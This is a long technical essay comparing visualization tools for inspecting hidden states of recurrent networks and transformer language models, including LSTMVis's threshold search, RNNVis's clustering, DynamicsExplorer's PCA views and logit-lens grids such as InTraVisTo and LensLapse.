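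The DRLViz experts were mostly looking for overall patterns, not exact values. They described units as blue, grey or orange, so a scale that sorts values into visible categories suited them. Research on time series also gives colour some support. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) describes an experiment in which people judged aggregates over a series more accurately from colour fields than from line charts, at every level of difficulty. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) reports that the choice of display changes which temporal patterns people perceive as similar, so it can also affect which rows a developer thinks belong together.

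In reply to LSTMVis, Jaunet and colleagues defend coloured rows as a way to spot trends and line them up with other timelines. They support these rows by citing an experiment by Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, *Evaluation of Alternative Glyph Designs for Time Series Data*, but its results are evidence against them. The 24 participants saw 48 small charts at a time, drawn as lines, coloured stripes or one of two circular designs. Those assigned to the trend task had to pick the chart with the largest fall from start to finish. Lines were generally a good choice for detecting both peaks and trends.

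The experiment by Fuchs and colleagues doesn't support LSTMVis either, because neither tool resembles the conditions they tested. Each line in the experiment had its own chart, 96 pixels high, whereas LSTMVis draws hundreds of lines on the same axes. The stripes were also 96 pixels high, but each of DRLViz's 128 rows can be at most eight pixels high on its intended screen.

Alignment is the stronger half of Jaunet and colleagues' reply, though it doesn't require colour. A line plot can share its time axis with other timelines, as LSTMVis's plot does with its words. But a heat map, unlike a line plot, gives each unit its own row at a fixed height, so a developer can lay a timeline such as "item in view" directly over a row and compare the two.

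LSTMVis itself uses heat maps in its list of search results. Each row is a matching passage, the rows are ranked, and the colour shows how many of the selected units are on. None of the three objections applies to these heat maps.

### Selecting the units

Strobelt and colleagues illustrate the selection with the words "a little prince". It takes up to four steps:

1. The developer brushes over the words.
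2. The developer sets a threshold ℓ, say 0.3, by moving a horizontal line on the plot. A unit counts as "on" at a time step if its value is at least ℓ, and as "off" otherwise.
3. LSTMVis collects the units that are on at every step of the range. This set is S1.
4. If the developer wants only units that switch on or off with the phrase, they extend a slider to the left or right. LSTMVis then removes any unit that is also on at the word just before or just after the range.

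In symbols, for a range from step a to step b,

S1 = {c : h(t, c) ≥ ℓ for every t from a to b},

where h(t, c) is the value of unit c at step t. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the set smaller or leaves it the same.

In the toy matrix from the beginning, if the developer brushes steps 2 and 3 with a threshold of 0.5, S1 contains only the flag unit, which is at 0.96 at both steps. The event unit is excluded because it has dropped to zero by step 3. If the developer also requires units to be off at step 4, the set is empty, because the flag unit is still on.

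An earlier prototype had users mark a range of values on the axis of each time step. This was laborious for long passages, and users felt disconnected from the text while working on the values. Using a single threshold instead lets users select words directly.

However, the threshold misses units that mark something with a strongly negative value. At step 3 of the toy matrix, the echo unit is at −0.96, as far from zero as the flag unit, but it counts as off. A unit's sign is arbitrary, so an equivalent network could have the echo unit at 0.96, where it would count as on. Whether a unit can qualify therefore depends partly on the sign it happened to get in training. A second threshold at −ℓ would catch strongly negative units too.

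### Ranking the matches

LSTMVis applies the same rule to other ranges in the dataset. For each candidate range, it forms the set S2 of units that are on throughout, and it ranks the candidates by three criteria in turn:

- the number of units that S2 shares with S1, written |S1 ∩ S2|, with more ranking higher;
- the number of units in either set, |S1 ∪ S2|, with fewer ranking higher;
- the length of the range, b − a, with longer ranges first as the formula is written.

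When two candidates share the same number of units with S1, the one with the smaller union is the one with fewer extra units. Suppose a layer has nine units and S1 = {2, 5, 7}. Five candidate passages would rank as follows:

| Rank | Units on throughout (S2) | Shared with S1 | Extra units | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 5, 7} | 3 | 0 | 5 words |
| 2 | {2, 5, 7} | 3 | 0 | 3 words |
| 3 | {2, 5, 7, 9} | 3 | 1 | 3 words |
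| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9} | 3 | 6 | 1 word |
| 5 | {2, 5} | 2 | 0 | 4 words |

The candidate {2, 5, 7} ranks above {2, 5, 7, 9} because unit 9 is an extra. Units 2, 5 and 7 are also on in every shorter stretch of the five-word passage, so without the length rule those stretches could tie with the full passage and clutter the results.

The order of the fourth and fifth candidates is more debatable. The fourth is a word at which every unit is on, so the developer learns little from it about units 2, 5 and 7. It still ranks above the fifth, a four-word passage that lacks only unit 7, because LSTMVis uses extra units only to break ties. A common measure of how similar two sets are, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union, would reverse the order, giving the fourth candidate 3/9 and the fifth 2/3. Strobelt and colleagues name other matching criteria as future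 work.

A dataset of a million steps contains about 500 billion possible ranges, too many to score. LSTMVis therefore considers only ranges in which at least a set number of the S1 units are on. To find them quickly, it uses run-length encoding, which stores each unit's row as a list of on and off stretches rather than as separate values.

The developer sees the top 50 matches, with a histogram of their lengths. They can also load annotations, such as each word's part of speech, which LSTMVis uses to colour the matches. Because the ranking compares sets of units rather than whole curves, a two-word phrase can match a six-word one, but the search does not distinguish between a unit with an activation of 0.31 and one at 0.95.

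### Brackets, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on a network whose hidden state they could predict. They invented a language of parentheses, nested up to four levels deep, and digits that give the current depth. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. Even before they made a selection, most lines in the plot moved at the parentheses. When they selected an opening parenthesis followed by a 4, they found several units that were on throughout the fourth level, and the same units were on at other fourth-level passages nearby.

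This shows that the method can find a counter where there is one. It adds little to what was known about the network, because earlier research had shown that LSTMs can learn simple counting languages.

The second network was a language model with two layers of 650 units, which the team trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text that includes articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. They selected "a very marked improvement" and required the units to switch off at "improvement". The matches were all noun phrases, although they began with different words. When the team selected "has invited" and left the end open, the matches were various verb phrases. The team had trained the network only to predict the next word, not to recognise phrases.

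Noun phrases are common in news text, so some of the noun matches would have occurred by chance, and the examples don't come with a base rate. The verb matches are harder to explain this way. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMVis cannot confirm or reject such a hypothesis, so they checked it outside the tool. They computed the set of active units for every multi-word phrase in the annotated text, encoded each set as a binary vector, and projected the vectors with PCA. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into separate regions.

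The check is much stronger evidence than a list of matches because it covers every phrase, not just the ones a developer selected. It shows that the units' on/off patterns differ between the two kinds of phrase. But the network updates its hidden state at every word, and verb phrases contain verbs, so the patterns could reflect the kinds of words in a phrase rather than the phrase itself. Running the same projection on the input word vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

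For the third case, the team trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs to predict the next chord. They found single units that followed an entire chord progression. One switched on at the start of the sequence I–V–vi–IV (the numerals give each chord's place in the key), stayed on through variants of different lengths, and switched off when the progression resolved. In text, they rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas.

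### The genomics model

In a fourth case, from biology, a researcher was using LSTMVis to debug a network that predicts where various proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. Discussions about this model led the team to add a zoom for long sequences, axes that adjust to the range of the activations, and support for any number of annotation tracks, so that experts could compare predictions with the true binding sites. One published view has seven tracks.

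The researcher noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned convolutional layer. Both findings helped in planning the next experiments, which makes this the most practical of the four cases.

This case also fits least well with starting from a hypothesis. Having mostly inactive units is a property of the whole layer, so a developer can see it on the full plot, where most of the lines would stay near zero, without selecting a passage or searching for matches. A heat map would show it at least as clearly, as a block of grey rows.

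### Finding only what one thought to select

The main weakness of searching from a selection is that developers find only what they thought to select. They could miss a unit like the one Expert 3 came across by chance in DRLViz, which was orange for the green armour, blue for only the red armour and grey for neither.

A developer using LSTMVis would have had to suspect that the network recorded the green armour, then select a stretch after the agent had seen it. With a positive threshold, the search would have returned similar stretches from other episodes, all consistent with that guess. But blue and grey would both have counted as off, so the unit would have looked like a simple flag for the green armour, and nothing in the results would have suggested a link to the red armour.

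Some developers may not have a hypothesis. Most people who tried LSTMVis's public demo loaded the datasets from its introductory video and did not explore further.

Overviews of recurrent networks can also be more useful than the LSTMVis team found them. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) describes a system that opens with a t-SNE projection of every hidden state from every test sequence. It colours each point by the prediction the network would make if the text ended there. For a network that classifies film reviews, pink means negative and blue means positive. The developer can pick a review and follow its path across the projection, for example from the positive region to the negative one, as the network processes more of the text.

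The different experiences may come from the networks' tasks. If a network sorts reviews into two classes, those classes give a natural way to colour every hidden state. A language model chooses among thousands of possible next words, so there is no equally obvious way to colour its hidden states. However, neither team compared the two approaches on the same network.

### The same dispute over learned features

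The same argument has come up again with large language models, where the rows are often learned features instead of units and there are far more of them. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with a small model that has about 65,000 features for each of 26 layers, or 1.7 million in all. They consider exploring so many features intractable and doubt that it is even meaningful, since many are of low quality. They also warn that projections distort which features are neighbours. In their tool, the developer instead supplies a set of concepts, such as animals and foods, and the tool retrieves only the features related to them.

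By contrast, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) argue in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that searching from a query is inherently local and does little to help users discover families of concepts or rare features. Their system arranges 36,864 features in a map with several levels of detail. They zoomed into a group of punctuation features and found a rare one for dashes and list markers, which few people would think to search for.

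Both tools, however, rely on short descriptions of each feature written by another language model. Yan and colleagues retrieve the features whose descriptions resemble the chosen concept, while Marcílio-Jr and Eler place features with similar descriptions close together on a map. If a description is wrong, the feature will be missing from Yan and colleagues' search results and misplaced on Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map.

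*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) combines the two approaches. The developer begins with a concept, and the tool recommends the layers whose features match it best. It then maps all the features of the chosen layer and highlights the region relevant to the concept, so the developer can also see what lies outside that region. Finally, the developer tests a feature by entering new sentences to see whether it responds, and by strengthening or weakening it to see whether the model's output changes. LSTMVis cannot do this last step because it works from a recorded table of hidden states and does not run the network.

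## Grouping or transforming units before drawing them

DRLViz and LSTMVis both draw the raw values of the units and rely on the developer to narrow them down. Ming and colleagues, who built RNNVis, think this doesn't work well for text. In their experiments, a single word generally changed almost every unit in the network, and a single unit could respond strongly to a set of words. A developer could study one unit's row for a long time without learning what the unit represents, and a large network can have thousands of rows. RNNVis therefore summarizes each unit's behavior, then groups the units and draws the groups.

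### What a word does to a unit

The summary starts from how a network classifies a text. After the last word, at step T, the network computes a score uᵢ · h(T) for each class i, where uᵢ is a list of learned weights. The probability of the class is proportional to the exponential of its score. Because the hidden state starts at zero, its final value is the sum of all its changes along the way:

h(T) = Δh(1) + Δh(2) + … + Δh(T), where Δh(t) = h(t) − h(t−1).

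The exponential turns this sum into a product with one factor per word:

exp(uᵢ · h(T)) = exp(uᵢ · Δh(1)) × … × exp(uᵢ · Δh(T)).

Each factor shows how much one word raises or lowers the class's probability before the network rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Ming and colleagues therefore treat Δh(t) as the network's response to word t.

The same word can produce different responses, since Δh(t) also depends on the previous hidden state. RNNVis averages over every occurrence of the word w in a set of texts to get the expected response:

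s(w) = the average of Δh(t) over all steps t at which the input is w.

This vector has one entry per unit. For an LSTM, RNNVis uses changes in the memory vector c instead. It describes each unit by the words with the largest expected responses in absolute value, so it includes strongly negative units, which LSTMVis's threshold misses.

The toy matrix from the beginning shows what the average keeps and loses. Its two "words" are picking up the key (step 2) and not picking it up (steps 1, 3 and 4).

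| Unit | Expected response to "key" | Expected response to "no key" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.96 | −0.32 |
| Flag | 0.96 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 |

The echo unit appears to respond to nothing because its swing to −0.96 at step 3 and its return to zero at step 4 cancel. The event and flag units respond identically to the key, although only the flag unit retains it. Expected response measures what happens when a word arrives but captures little of how long the effect lasts, which is a serious omission for a network with a memory.

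### Memory chips and word clouds

The expected responses form a large table of words against units. Ming and colleagues treat each entry as the weight of a link between one word and one unit. They then use spectral co-clustering to group the words and units at the same time, so that strongly linked words and units tend to end up together.

RNNVis draws each unit as a small square and packs each cluster's squares into a rectangle called a memory chip. The chips form a column, and word clouds around it show the clusters of words. A line between a chip and a cloud shows the units' average expected response to those words, in orange if positive and blue if negative. Clicking a word colours each square by its unit's response to that word. The display can hold 20 clusters and 2,000 units, while Strobelt and colleagues found their line plot hard to analyse as a whole at 500 units.

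This main view has no time axis. A separate view shows a sentence over time, with a small bar chart for each word and one bar per cluster. Each bar shows the cluster's average positive and negative activation and how much the word changed them. A marker above the bar shows how much the cluster kept from the previous step. With ten clusters, the developer reads ten bars per word instead of hundreds of rows.

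Averaging can also hide responses that have opposite signs. In one LSTM, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but in opposite directions. If two such units were in the same cluster, their responses would partly cancel in the line to the word cloud, even though a unit's sign is arbitrary. The sentence view avoids this by adding up positive and negative values separately.

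### What people found with RNNVis

Two experts, one in deep learning and one in language processing, helped design RNNVis, co-wrote the paper, and worked on its two main case studies. The case studies therefore show what people can do with a tool they already know well.

The first expert examined language models trained on the Penn Treebank. The smallest, an LSTM with 200 units per layer, had not been trained to recognise parts of speech, but prepositions such as "with" and "for" shared one word cloud, and modal verbs such as "would" and "should" shared another.

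The expert then compared an LSTM with a plain recurrent network, both with 600 units per layer. The plain network changed its hidden state much more at each word, while the LSTM made smaller updates, which may help it retain information for longer. A GRU's responses looked more like the LSTM's. Ming and colleagues suggest that this may explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly.

Their own results contradict this. They report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The GRU scored 116.4 on the test set, close to the plain network's 119.9 and far from the LSTM's 93.5. Two networks can therefore look alike in this display and still perform very differently.

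The second expert studied a GRU with 50 units that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. With two clusters, one word cloud was mostly positive and the other mostly negative, but "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative cloud. Investigating their absence revealed that the data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%. Ming and colleagues don't specify whether they also balanced the test reviews. If they did, the two accuracies are hard to compare. The word cloud gave the expert a reason to check the data, though counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance faster.

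In a smaller study of Shakespeare's works, the network responded similarly to old and modern forms of the same word, such as "hath" and "has", but differently to "thou" and "you". A specialist in classic literature explained that "thou" was singular and often informal, while "you" was plural and polite.

Four other people, two machine learning researchers and two graduate students, reviewed the tool. After a demonstration, they explored the Yelp networks from before and after the balancing and guessed which performed better. All four were right, which had a one in sixteen chance of happening at random, and they could point to the negative words that the better network had picked up. One reviewer at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network.

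### Measurements instead of words

Expected response requires inputs that recur, as words do, but sensor readings rarely repeat exactly. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, where the networks forecast air pollution in Hong Kong. The inputs are readings such as wind speed and sulphur dioxide from 40 areas around the target location.

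The tool MultiRNNExplorer measures how strongly a unit is linked to an input. It splits the time steps into three groups, according to whether the input's reading is in the lowest quarter, the middle half or the highest quarter. It then compares the distribution of the unit's values in each group with the distribution over all steps, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. The largest of the three results is the strength of the link. Flipping the unit's sign doesn't change this score, and a change in the spread of the unit's values can affect it even when their average stays the same.

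Shen and colleagues found that the co-clustering method used in RNNVis scored poorly on a standard measure of cluster quality. The method paired each cluster of units with exactly one cluster of inputs, although a group of units may respond to several kinds of input. Clustering the units and the inputs separately worked better on their data.

The clusters still show less about the network than they seem to. Two sizes of airborne particle, PM2.5 and PM10, always ended up in the same cluster, and a domain expert explained that their levels are highly correlated. But two readings that rise and fall together divide the time steps into nearly the same three groups, so any unit would get nearly the same score for both, even in an untrained network.

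### Components in place of units

*DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee et al., 2020) objects to drawing raw hidden states because of the familiar problem of scale and because heat maps and line plots give every unit equal prominence, whether or not it affects what the network does.

Their network controls a robot arm that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball from the outer ring to the centre. At each video frame, the network either tilts the maze in one of four directions or does nothing. Its memory is an LSTM with 256 units. He and colleagues trained the network in simulation, then tested it with 12 starting positions and 10 levels of friction, for a total of 120 episodes of up to 400 frames each.

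They pool the hidden states from all the episodes and apply PCA:

h′ = (h − h̄)M.

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, and M is a rotation matrix whose columns are the principal components. Each row of the heat map shows one component over time. The rows run from highest variance to lowest, and the tool draws only those needed to cover more than 90% of the variance. Because of the pooling, each row represents the same mixture of units in every episode.

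Drawing principal components instead of individual units answers LSTMVis's objection that the order of rows in a heat map is meaningless. Shuffling the units or flipping their signs also leaves the component rows unchanged, because PCA depends only on the hidden states' positions relative to one another. Only the sign of each component remains arbitrary.

The drawback of PCA is that it hides the individual units. Each row can mix all 256 of them, so if the network has a flag unit, PCA may spread its activity over several rows and blend it with other signals.

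### From components to actions

To address their second objection, He and colleagues calculate how much each component contributes to each action. The network multiplies its hidden state by a table of weights W to get a score for each action, then takes the action with the highest score. (This W is different from the recurrent weights in the earlier equations.) The contribution of component j takes three steps:

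1. Set all the other components to zero, which gives the vector h′(j).
2. Multiply by M⁻¹ to convert this vector back into values for the 256 units.
3. Multiply by W to get the effect on the action scores.

In one line,

c(j) = h′(j) M⁻¹ W.

The formula requires W to have one row per unit and one column per action. The paper describes W the other way round, so readers must transpose W before using the formula.

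For a given action, M⁻¹W multiplies each component by a fixed number. A component with a value of 3 and a multiplier of 0.01 adds 0.03 to the action's score, while one with a value of 0.2 and a multiplier of 2 adds 0.4. The first component would therefore stand out more than the second in a heat map of component values, but less in a heat map of contributions.

However, a large contribution doesn't always influence the choice of action. If a component adds 2 to all five scores, the same action still scores highest, so a developer needs to compare contributions across actions. The formula also covers only the current action, although the hidden state feeds into the next step and can affect later actions. He et al. acknowledge that DynamicsExplorer also ignores the LSTM's memory vector c.

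### Comparing and searching episodes

Developers often want to compare a failed run with a successful one, but the ball may move faster in one than in the other. DynamicsExplorer aligns them by dynamic time warping, which lets one frame in the first run match several frames in the second. The method fills in a table D:

D(i, j) = dist(pᵢ, qⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)}.

The series p and q hold either ball positions or hidden states, and dist is the distance between two of their entries. Along the first row and column, the method adds each distance to the previous total. The last cell gives the total mismatch, and tracing the path with the smallest total back from it shows which frames correspond. DynamicsExplorer then draws the differences between the aligned hidden states as a heat map.

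A variant called SUBDTW searches for a short pattern within longer episodes. It changes the first row to D(0, j) = dist(p₀, qⱼ), so that a match can begin at any frame without a penalty for the frames before it. For example, a search for the pattern 1, 3 in the series 0, 1, 1, 3, 0 produces this table:

| Pattern value | Series: 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
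| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The zero in the bottom row marks a perfect match that ends at the fourth value. Ordinary time warping would put a 1 there, because it must include the first value of the series. Unlike LSTMVis's search, this search compares actual values, including negative ones.

He and colleagues used these methods to study runs in which the ball overshot a gate. They fixed this fault with a short round of extra training, and compared matching runs from before and after it. The hidden states were very similar until just before the overshoot, when several components diverged. The team searched all the episodes for the pattern in those components, and in the six closest matches the ball overshot near the same gate.

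He and colleagues conclude that the pattern contributed to the overshooting. But the ball was near the same gate in all six matches, so the components may simply have encoded its position. Changing the components while the network ran would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they leave such interventions to future work.

In another search, they found two components that tracked the ball's position and the maze's tilt near a particular gate. Both also contributed strongly to the action the network was taking. They could not find a relationship that held across the whole maze, so they could interpret even these rows only locally.

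### High variance, little effect

The 90% rule can leave out components worth seeing, because they aren't always the ones that vary most. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce a signal that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue. In a network with small output weights, the top two components were enough to reconstruct the output with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. In a network with large output weights, R² was 0.005, and the top two components rotated in the same direction whichever way the output turned.

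In the second network, five components covered 90% of the variance, but Schuessler and colleagues needed eight to reconstruct the output with an R² above 0.9. A developer who applied the 90% rule would have seen only the first five. DynamicsExplorer's contribution formula can't recover rows that the tool has already dropped. It would be safer to calculate contributions for all 256 components first and then choose which to draw.

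The bias can also affect clustering. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small feedforward network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. It classified new inputs perfectly by both features, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a clustering method might therefore group these units with units that encode only the easy feature.

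Replacing PCA with learned features may not solve the problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations also favour high-variance features.

PCA can create misleading patterns as well as hide real ones. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Maxwell Shinn showing that PCA can produce oscillating components from data that merely change smoothly over time. A rolling ball moves smoothly, so a row that swings regularly between positive and negative could come from PCA rather than from a rhythm in the network.

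### Rare units and the link to the data

Averages work best when many units have the same function. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found a function that depended heavily on individual units. They masked each of a network's 1,300 units in turn and tested whether the network still predicted the right verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". Masking one unit cut accuracy from 92% to 48% on sentences like this one, where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. A second unit was similarly important for singular subjects.

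Both units were in a layer of 650. If RNNVis divided that layer into ten clusters, each would contain 65 units on average, and one decisive unit would barely affect the result. The expected response would dilute the unit's effect further, because it averages over all the places where a noun occurs, while these units mainly store whether the subject is singular or plural. Similarly, Lakretz and colleagues found that the singular unit's importance emerged only in sentences designed to test it, and that masking the unit had no comparable effect on a mixed collection of natural sentences.

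Their results also partly support Ming and colleagues. When the subject and verb were close together, masking any single unit did little harm, because the network also stored the subject's number in a pattern spread over many units. A display of individual rows would make that pattern hard to see.

While developing LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues tried reducing the number of dimensions and removing units automatically. They left both methods out because the results were harder to interpret once the tool lost its direct connection to the data. They judged this from their design work and don't report a user study comparing the versions.

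DynamicsExplorer restores much of that connection by drawing the ball and the maze under the heat map and returning actual episodes from its searches. But an expert still has to decide which components to search for, and He et al. would like the tool to find the important patterns automatically.

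## Language models: rows that show predictions or learned features

A developer using DynamicsExplorer has to work out what each component means. Many tools for language models aim to save the developer this work by displaying readable text, such as a word in each cell or a short description of each feature. This text comes from an extra decoding or labelling step, which can introduce errors.

### A vector for every token at every layer

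Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adds its results to them. The columns of an activation matrix are still positions in a sequence, but each layer has its own matrix.

Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 units in each vector. A 128-token passage produces about 7.7 million numbers, over 100 times as many as DRLViz draws for an episode four times as long. ConceptViz (Li et al.) also argues that drawing every unit would not help much, because single units usually respond to several unrelated concepts.

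A transformer's memory also differs from that of a recurrent network, which has to carry every fact forward in its hidden state. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw directly on the vectors at earlier positions. A fact can stay in the column where it first appeared, and no row has to remain active until the network uses it. Searching for rows that stay on, as the DRLViz experts did, could miss such a fact.

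### Decoding an intermediate vector

The last step of a transformer converts the top layer's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same step to the vectors at lower layers. (Logits are the scores that the network converts into probabilities.) It works as follows:

1. Take the vector x at one layer and one position.
2. Divide it by its typical size, the square root of the average squared value.
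3. Multiply it by the output table W, which has one column per token, to get a score for each token.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities and show the most probable token.

In the notation of Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, this is

P = softmax( x / √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²) · W),

where d is the number of units and softmax takes the exponential of each score and rescales the results to add up to 1.

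Suppose a network has two units and three possible tokens, with columns (2, 0) for "Tokyo", (0, 2) for "the" and (−1, −1) for "business". The vector (4, 2) has a typical size of √10, so step 2 gives about (1.26, 0.63). The scores are 2.53, 1.26 and −1.90, and the probabilities are 0.77, 0.22 and 0.01, so the cell shows "Tokyo".

Repeating this for every layer and position produces a grid of words, with one row per layer. Layers have a natural order, so LSTMVis's objection that heat maps order their rows arbitrarily does not apply.

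The grid needs more room than a heat map because each cell must hold a word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid that fits 8 to 12 layers on the screen, while the largest model the tool offers has 126. Developers can, for instance, collapse groups of layers or show only every second layer. PatchLens also swaps the axes, with tokens as rows and layers as columns.

### A digit in the wrong place

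InTraVisTo lets the developer colour the grid by the probability of the displayed token or by entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are across possible tokens. It can also decode only what one part of a layer added to the vector. A separate flow diagram shows estimates of how much each part contributed to the output. The attention links can make this diagram hard to read, so the developer can keep only the strongest few.

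Brunello and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, to reverse the number 13843234. The model output 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. In the grid, the wrong digit became probable one layer later than the correct digits, and its cells stayed paler up to the top layer. When the team decoded only what the feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) had added, an 8 appeared in the fourth layer from the top. They suggest that the network computed the correct digit but failed to carry it to the output.

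To test this, they edited the vector. InTraVisTo can replace one token's direction with another's:

h′ = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old).

Here e_old and e_new are the two tokens' vectors, scaled to length 1, and h · e_old measures how much of the old token h contains. Replacing the 3 with an 8 put both digits in the right place, but the model then added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that the upper layers can pass on an inserted 8. Inserting any other digit might have made the model print that digit, so the result doesn't show that the network had computed the 8 itself and then lost it.

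Mistral also has separate tables for reading tokens in and writing them out. By default, InTraVisTo blends the two according to depth:

W(l) = (1 − l/L) W_in + (l/L) W_out,

where l is the layer, L is the number of layers, and W_in is the input table turned on its side to match W_out. The bottom rows are therefore readable partly because the tool decodes them with the input table, which tends to return the input words. Halfway up, the tool uses an equal mixture of the two tables, which the network itself never does.

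### The capital of Japan across 38 checkpoints

A grid normally shows a finished model. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) adds a slider that switches between training checkpoints while the input text stays the same, so the developer can watch the words in the grid change as the network learns.

Their main example is Pythia-70M, a small model whose makers published its checkpoints, with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". LensLapse has 38 checkpoints for it, from step 0 to step 143,000. At step 16 the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. By step 512, very common tokens fill much of the grid. "Tokyo" first becomes the top prediction at step 8,000, in the highest layer only. The column above the final "of" then looks like this:

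| Layer | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (top) | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| 5 | Japan | Tokyo |
| 4 | the | capital |
| 3 | the | business |
| 2 | the | producing |
| 1 | a | such |

Clicking the top cell pins it and plots its probabilities over all 38 checkpoints. "Tokyo" is the top prediction at only 10 checkpoints, and it is not on top for most of the time between steps 12,000 and 56,000. Its probability falls to 0.030 at step 32,000 and recovers to 0.082 by the end. The probability of "The" peaks in the middle of training and then declines.

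The final 0.082 means that the finished model gives almost 92% of the probability to other tokens. The cell reads only "Tokyo", which can make the model look more certain than it is. The developer can see the uncertainty from the cell's colour and from the list of the top ten tokens, which appears when they hover over the cell.

In the top row, the logit lens performs exactly the calculation that produces the model's output, so the row shows the actual rise, fall and recovery of "Tokyo" in the model's predictions. A developer could have plotted these changes without the lens. The grid adds the lower rows, which suggest that the answer first appeared at layer 6 and later at layer 5 as well. That interpretation depends on whether the lens works at those layers.

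Two other views summarize the whole training history. The acquisition map colours each cell by the checkpoint at which it first showed its final answer, and the other view highlights the cells that differ from a chosen checkpoint. Okada and colleagues use these first appearances to describe a progression from code (step 1,000) through idioms and grammar (2,000 to 3,000) to facts ("Tokyo" at 8,000 and "Washington" at 32,000). They base this on a handful of prompts, and the steps vary between models. "Tokyo" first reaches the top at step 72,000 in a model with 14 million weights, 8,000 in one with 70 million, and 32,000 in one with 160 million. An answer can also lose the top place later. At step 32,000, the largest of the three models learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but "Paris" had slipped to third place by the end of training.

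The tool runs small models in the web browser, so file size matters. Okada and colleagues found that storing the weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to shrink them, changed the predicted words. At the last checkpoint, the top layer's predictions matched the full-precision ones in only 52% or 71% of cases, depending on the method. With 16-bit storage, they always matched.

### Wrong words at early layers

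The logit lens decodes every layer as if it represented information in the same way as the last one. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers.

Suppose an earlier layer of the two-unit network holds the same information with the units swapped, as (2, 4), and a later layer swaps them back. The network loses no information, but the logit lens at the earlier layer gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "Tokyo" 0.22. The wrong word appears with as much confidence as the right one did, so the cell's colour doesn't reveal the error.

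The words shown for early layers are often odd. The bottom row of LensLapse's grid for the fully trained Pythia-70M shows "mother" under "The" and "finest" under "is". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the lens's early predictions, most likely because the vocabulary contains so many of them.

The failure can extend far up the network. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. It also lists BLOOM, which LensLapse offers, among the models for which the lens failed to produce plausible predictions. LensLapse checks each model it converts, but only by comparing the top row with the model's real output. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate predictions can be brittle and leave a better lens to future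 work.

The tuned lens is one such improvement. It learns a correction for each layer, in the form of a table of weights and an offset, that converts the layer's vector into the last layer's format before decoding. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, measuring how often the top prediction was right:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
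| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

A lens can score low because the network has not yet computed the answer. But the tuned lens reads the same vectors as the logit lens, so the 8.2 points it gains at layer 6 reflect information that was already there. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), for example, the steps by which a model gets from "best of times" to "worst" appear only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens. A developer relying on the logit lens would have placed the start of the computation six layers too late.

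Lincroft and colleagues nevertheless chose the logit lens for PatchLens, because a tuned lens has to be trained separately for each model and adds a step that the model doesn't perform. The logit lens is simpler and takes less work to set up, but the words it produces at early layers are still unreliable. PatchLens states the method's limits next to the words.

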